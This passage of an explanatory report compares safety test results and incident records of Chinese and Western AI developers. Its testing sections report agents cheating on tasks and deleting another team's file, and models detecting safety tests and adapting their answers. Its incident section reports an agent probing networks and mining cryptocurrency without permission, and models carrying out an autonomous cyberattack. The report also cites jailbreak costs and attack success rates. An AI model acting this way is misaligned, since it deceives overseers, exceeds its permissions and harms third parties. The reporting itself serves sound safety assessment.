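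CAISI later found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had "mixed" safeguards, a milder finding than the earlier one. The two evaluations tested different companies' models, so the difference doesn't establish that Chinese safeguards have improved.

In July 2025, the Chinese state institute CAICT released results for 15 models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. According to ChinAI, it rated two models high risk, nine medium and three low, and put one in the safest category, "controllable". CAICT didn't include any Western models in that set, so the ratings can't be used to compare these models with Grok or Mistral's models.

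The ratings show that Chinese testers find faults in Chinese models. CAICT also reported that harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model, which it didn't name, rose by 200% under attack. ChinAI notes that most of the results in CAICT's November 2025 report are anonymous, which makes them of little use to outsiders comparing companies.

### Grok and Chinese models in the same tests

Other testers have compared xAI's models with Chinese ones, often with similar results. The security company F5 ranks models every month by how well they resist attack. In August 2026, xAI's Grok 4.5 entered the ranking at the bottom and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 entered at the top, according to F5's *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026). Among 31 models, DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked 22nd for security, GLM-5.2 24th and DeepSeek V4 Flash 28th. All three were in the top ten for capability.

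Another Chinese model, MiniMax-M3, ranked tenth for security. F5 concludes that the gap between capability and security "follows the model rather than the license", since Grok 4.5 is closed and has the same problem as the open models. The rankings support this, and the developer's nationality explains them no better than the license does. F5 sells protection for AI systems, so it has an interest in finding weak ones, but that interest wouldn't obviously favour one country.

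EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* (2026) gives preliminary safety scores that are even closer. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 70 points, Grok 4.20 has 71 and Gemini 3.1 Pro has 73, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads with 81.

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, tracks a risk index for families of models over time and reports the trends in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk throughout. For DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, the risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical misuse rose early and then fell. The loss-of-control risk of xAI's Grok increased sharply, and Tencent's Hunyuan models became riskier in biology. Meta and Mistral don't feature in these trends. Concordia's criticism of Tencent suggests that it doesn't always go easier on Chinese companies, as a Chinese organisation might.

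FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tested only American models. It ran several hundred thousand prompts against four of them and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak", meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The fields included chemical, biological and cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports these results:

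| Model | Estimated cost to an attacker |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all fields, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, probably over $14,000 |

FAR.AI didn't test any Chinese, Meta or Mistral models. Its results are still relevant to the Chinese companies because they show how weak a closed American model's safeguards can be. They also cast doubt on how well a C in the index reflects a company's safeguards, since Google DeepMind got one with Gemini 3.1 Pro as its flagship. FAR.AI says the models could be easier to break than its leaderboard shows, because it didn't try every known attack and a skilled attacker could do better.

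### Whether open models behave worse

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and covers 78 models. Its main tests include attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons, and a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Whitehead (2026) reported in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open models fared worst.

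In Gray Swan's November red-teaming competition, testers broke the safeguards of Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model from the American company Nvidia, on 11.4% of attempts, the highest rate of any model tested. The lowest rate was 0.3%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra. The scores Gray Swan features on its front page are for OpenAI and Google models, so they don't show how Meta, xAI or Mistral compares with the Chinese companies.

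Closed models can also do badly. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one test scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file that another team was using. Gray Swan reports a cheating rate of 8.0% for another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon. Models from the same company can therefore differ by more than 50 percentage points, so one model is not a good basis for judging any of the six low-graded companies.

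Open models may score poorly partly because of how they are tested. For the 56-model safety index introduced in *Toward a safer future* (2026), Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' own services but runs open models locally, without separate safety filters. This matches what an attacker can do. It is a less fair measure of the chatbots that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral run themselves, where they can add filters.

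Arena, whose leaderboard FLI used to choose which companies to grade, avoided this problem by testing only open models. In December 2026 it gave 15 of them 735 dangerous requests, drawn from 180,000 real conversations and involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. Each model acted as an agent in an isolated environment and received each request five times. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs, according to *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

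Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, had the lowest rate, 3.6%. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI, came second with 8.4%, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash, also Chinese, came last with 44.2%. 凤凰网 names no model from the six low-graded companies, and the test didn't include Meta's and xAI's closed models, so it doesn't show how they compare with Chinese ones. But all the models tested had open weights, and two Chinese companies still finished near opposite ends, so neither openness nor nationality explains a difference that large.

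### What the tests can miss

HarmBench and TrustLLM test a model with one message at a time, but a determined person can send many. Cisco's *proprietary problems* (2026) found that the success rate of single-message attacks was a poor predictor of the success rate over a whole conversation. For Gemini 3 Pro, the two rates differed by 55 percentage points. Cisco, which sells AI security products, adds that many safety benchmarks correlate more strongly with a model's general ability than with its safety. If so, Mistral's poor results may partly reflect lower general ability.

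Different tests also rank the same models differently. GPT-5.5 is near the top on HELM Safety and AIR-Bench, but it scored only 65 on F5's security index in May 2026. Alibaba's largest open Qwen3.5 model scored 78, having just fallen from 92, according to F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026). A model's weights don't change after release, so the drop probably came from a change in the test or in how F5 ran it.

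Models can sometimes detect safety tests. OpenAI has reported that its newer models increasingly do so and adapt their answers, according to the news site AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would get too high a score. If more capable models are better at detecting tests, the leaders' scores may be more inflated than those of Mistral or DeepSeek, and the real gap could be smaller than the measured one. Nobody has shown how large this effect is for the models in the index.

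The results still have some value despite these problems. OpenAI and Anthropic score best in most of the tests that include them, whoever runs them. The order of the low-graded companies is much less certain, except that Mistral ranks last on the benchmarks FLI used.

### Harms on record

Tests measure what a model might do. For this edition, FLI also gave reviewers a record of serious incidents, including how each became known.

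| Company | Main incident | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok made sexualised images of real people, including children | Journalists and outside researchers |
| Meta | Platforms endangered children, and chatbots had sexual conversations with minors | New Mexico's attorney general |
| Alibaba Cloud | An AI agent mined cryptocurrency without permission | Alibaba's own researchers |
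| DeepSeek | A database of users' chats was open to anyone | The security company Wiz |
| Z.ai | Its chatbot collected more data than users had authorised | A Chinese government cybersecurity centre |
| Mistral | Hackers stole source code and training data | The hackers, who threatened to publish it |

The Grok case is the worst for users. Grok produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudified" images an hour on the social network X over one 24-hour period. Researchers estimated that it made about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including about 23,000 of children. xAI first blamed its users, then restricted editing images of real people. Investigators found that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app and post them on X.

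xAI and Mistral both got an F for current harms, but for nearly opposite reasons. Mistral had the worst benchmark scores and no comparable scandal. xAI had middling benchmark scores, and they gave no warning of what Grok would do once X's users could ask it to edit photographs.

A New Mexico jury found Meta liable for misleading consumers about safety and endangering children, and ordered it to pay $375 million. The verdict is good evidence of how Meta treats child safety, but it was about the company's platforms, so the $375 million doesn't measure harm from its AI models. Meta had asked the court to keep any mention of AI chatbots out of the trial. The state's filings alleged that Mark Zuckerberg had approved letting minors use romantic and sexual chatbots despite staff warnings. Meta called the allegation inaccurate.

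In Alibaba's case, researchers were training a fairly small agent called ROME. Without being told to, it probed internal networks, opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency. Alibaba's firewall detected this activity, and the researchers described the episode in their paper. Reviewers thought the company had "properly addressed it".

This kind of failure has also happened outside China. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, the platform Hugging Face detected an autonomous cyberattack that OpenAI then traced to its own models. OpenAI's models attacked another company, whereas Alibaba's agent is known only to have misused Alibaba's computers.

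Beside the ROME incident, FLI's grading sheet for Alibaba lists survey answers about a 24-hour emergency team and tested procedures for withdrawing a model, but Alibaba Cloud didn't return the survey. The answers may be Z.ai's, since FLI praises Z.ai elsewhere for its incident-response infrastructure. If so, reviewers may have given Alibaba credit for Z.ai's preparations.

DeepSeek's exposed database held more than a million records, including users' chats in plain text. DeepSeek secured it within about half an hour of Wiz's attempts to contact the company but never replied. This exposure and Z.ai's excessive data collection were ordinary carelessness with data, and neither is much evidence of how the companies' models behave. Mistral was the victim of its incident and said its core systems and user data were unaffected.

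### Military use

Meta, xAI and Mistral openly seek military work. Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies in November 2024 and is developing battlefield glasses with the weapons company Anduril. xAI has a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and a later deal was to give about 3 million military and civilian staff access to Grok-based tools. Mistral works with the armed forces of France, Singapore and Luxembourg, and defence brings in 10–15% of its revenue. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has said that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business".

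The evidence about the Chinese companies consists mostly of American allegations. The US Commerce Department put Z.ai on a trade blacklist in January 2025 for advancing China's military modernisation. Z.ai said the decision had no factual basis. A White House memo accused Alibaba of helping Chinese military operations against American targets. Alibaba called the accusation "completely false", and the *Financial Times* couldn't verify it. Alibaba did have documented ties with the state-owned arms maker Norinco between 2015 and 2019.

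Norinco has also shown a military vehicle that runs on DeepSeek's AI. Because DeepSeek's weights are open, Norinco could have built it without DeepSeek's help. An American official says DeepSeek has given the Chinese military more than its open models, and DeepSeek hasn't responded.

These two kinds of evidence don't support a ranking. Western companies announce their contracts, so reviewers can see what they have agreed to, but nobody outside China can easily check how much military work the Chinese companies do. The indicator probably had little effect on the low grades, since FLI says reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic.

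### Whether fewer reported incidents mean fewer harms

The Chinese companies' incidents look minor beside those of Meta and xAI, and some of that difference is probably real. Grok and Meta's chatbots reach huge audiences through social networks, and both companies allowed sexual content that Chinese regulators would quickly punish. A Chinese company that let its chatbot undress people in images on a public platform for two weeks would risk losing its licence to operate.

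But harms also come to light in different ways. An American state sued Meta and made the company's internal documents public. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides, and three teenagers have brought a class action against xAI. None of the incidents FLI records for Chinese companies came to light through a lawsuit or a Chinese newspaper. According to ChinAI's summary of an interview with the law professor Zhang Linghan, Chinese regulation of frontier AI relies mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and "timely reporting to the government". These reports reach FLI only if officials publish them, as they did with Z.ai's data collection.

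Mistral's record is about as short as the Chinese companies', even though it operates in a country with independent courts and a free press. A company can therefore have a short record without official secrecy. Mistral sells mainly to businesses, which are less likely than parents or teenagers to take complaints to newspapers.

Open weights also make some harms hard to trace, because the developer and the victim may never learn which model a fraudster ran on a private computer. FLI's record will miss such cases for Chinese and French developers alike.

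The record is good evidence against xAI and Meta, because those harms happened and many people documented them. It is much weaker evidence in favour of Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. A scandal on Grok's scale would be hard to hide, but a suicide linked to a Chinese chatbot, or an agent's escape from a Chinese company's test environment, could easily go unreported abroad.
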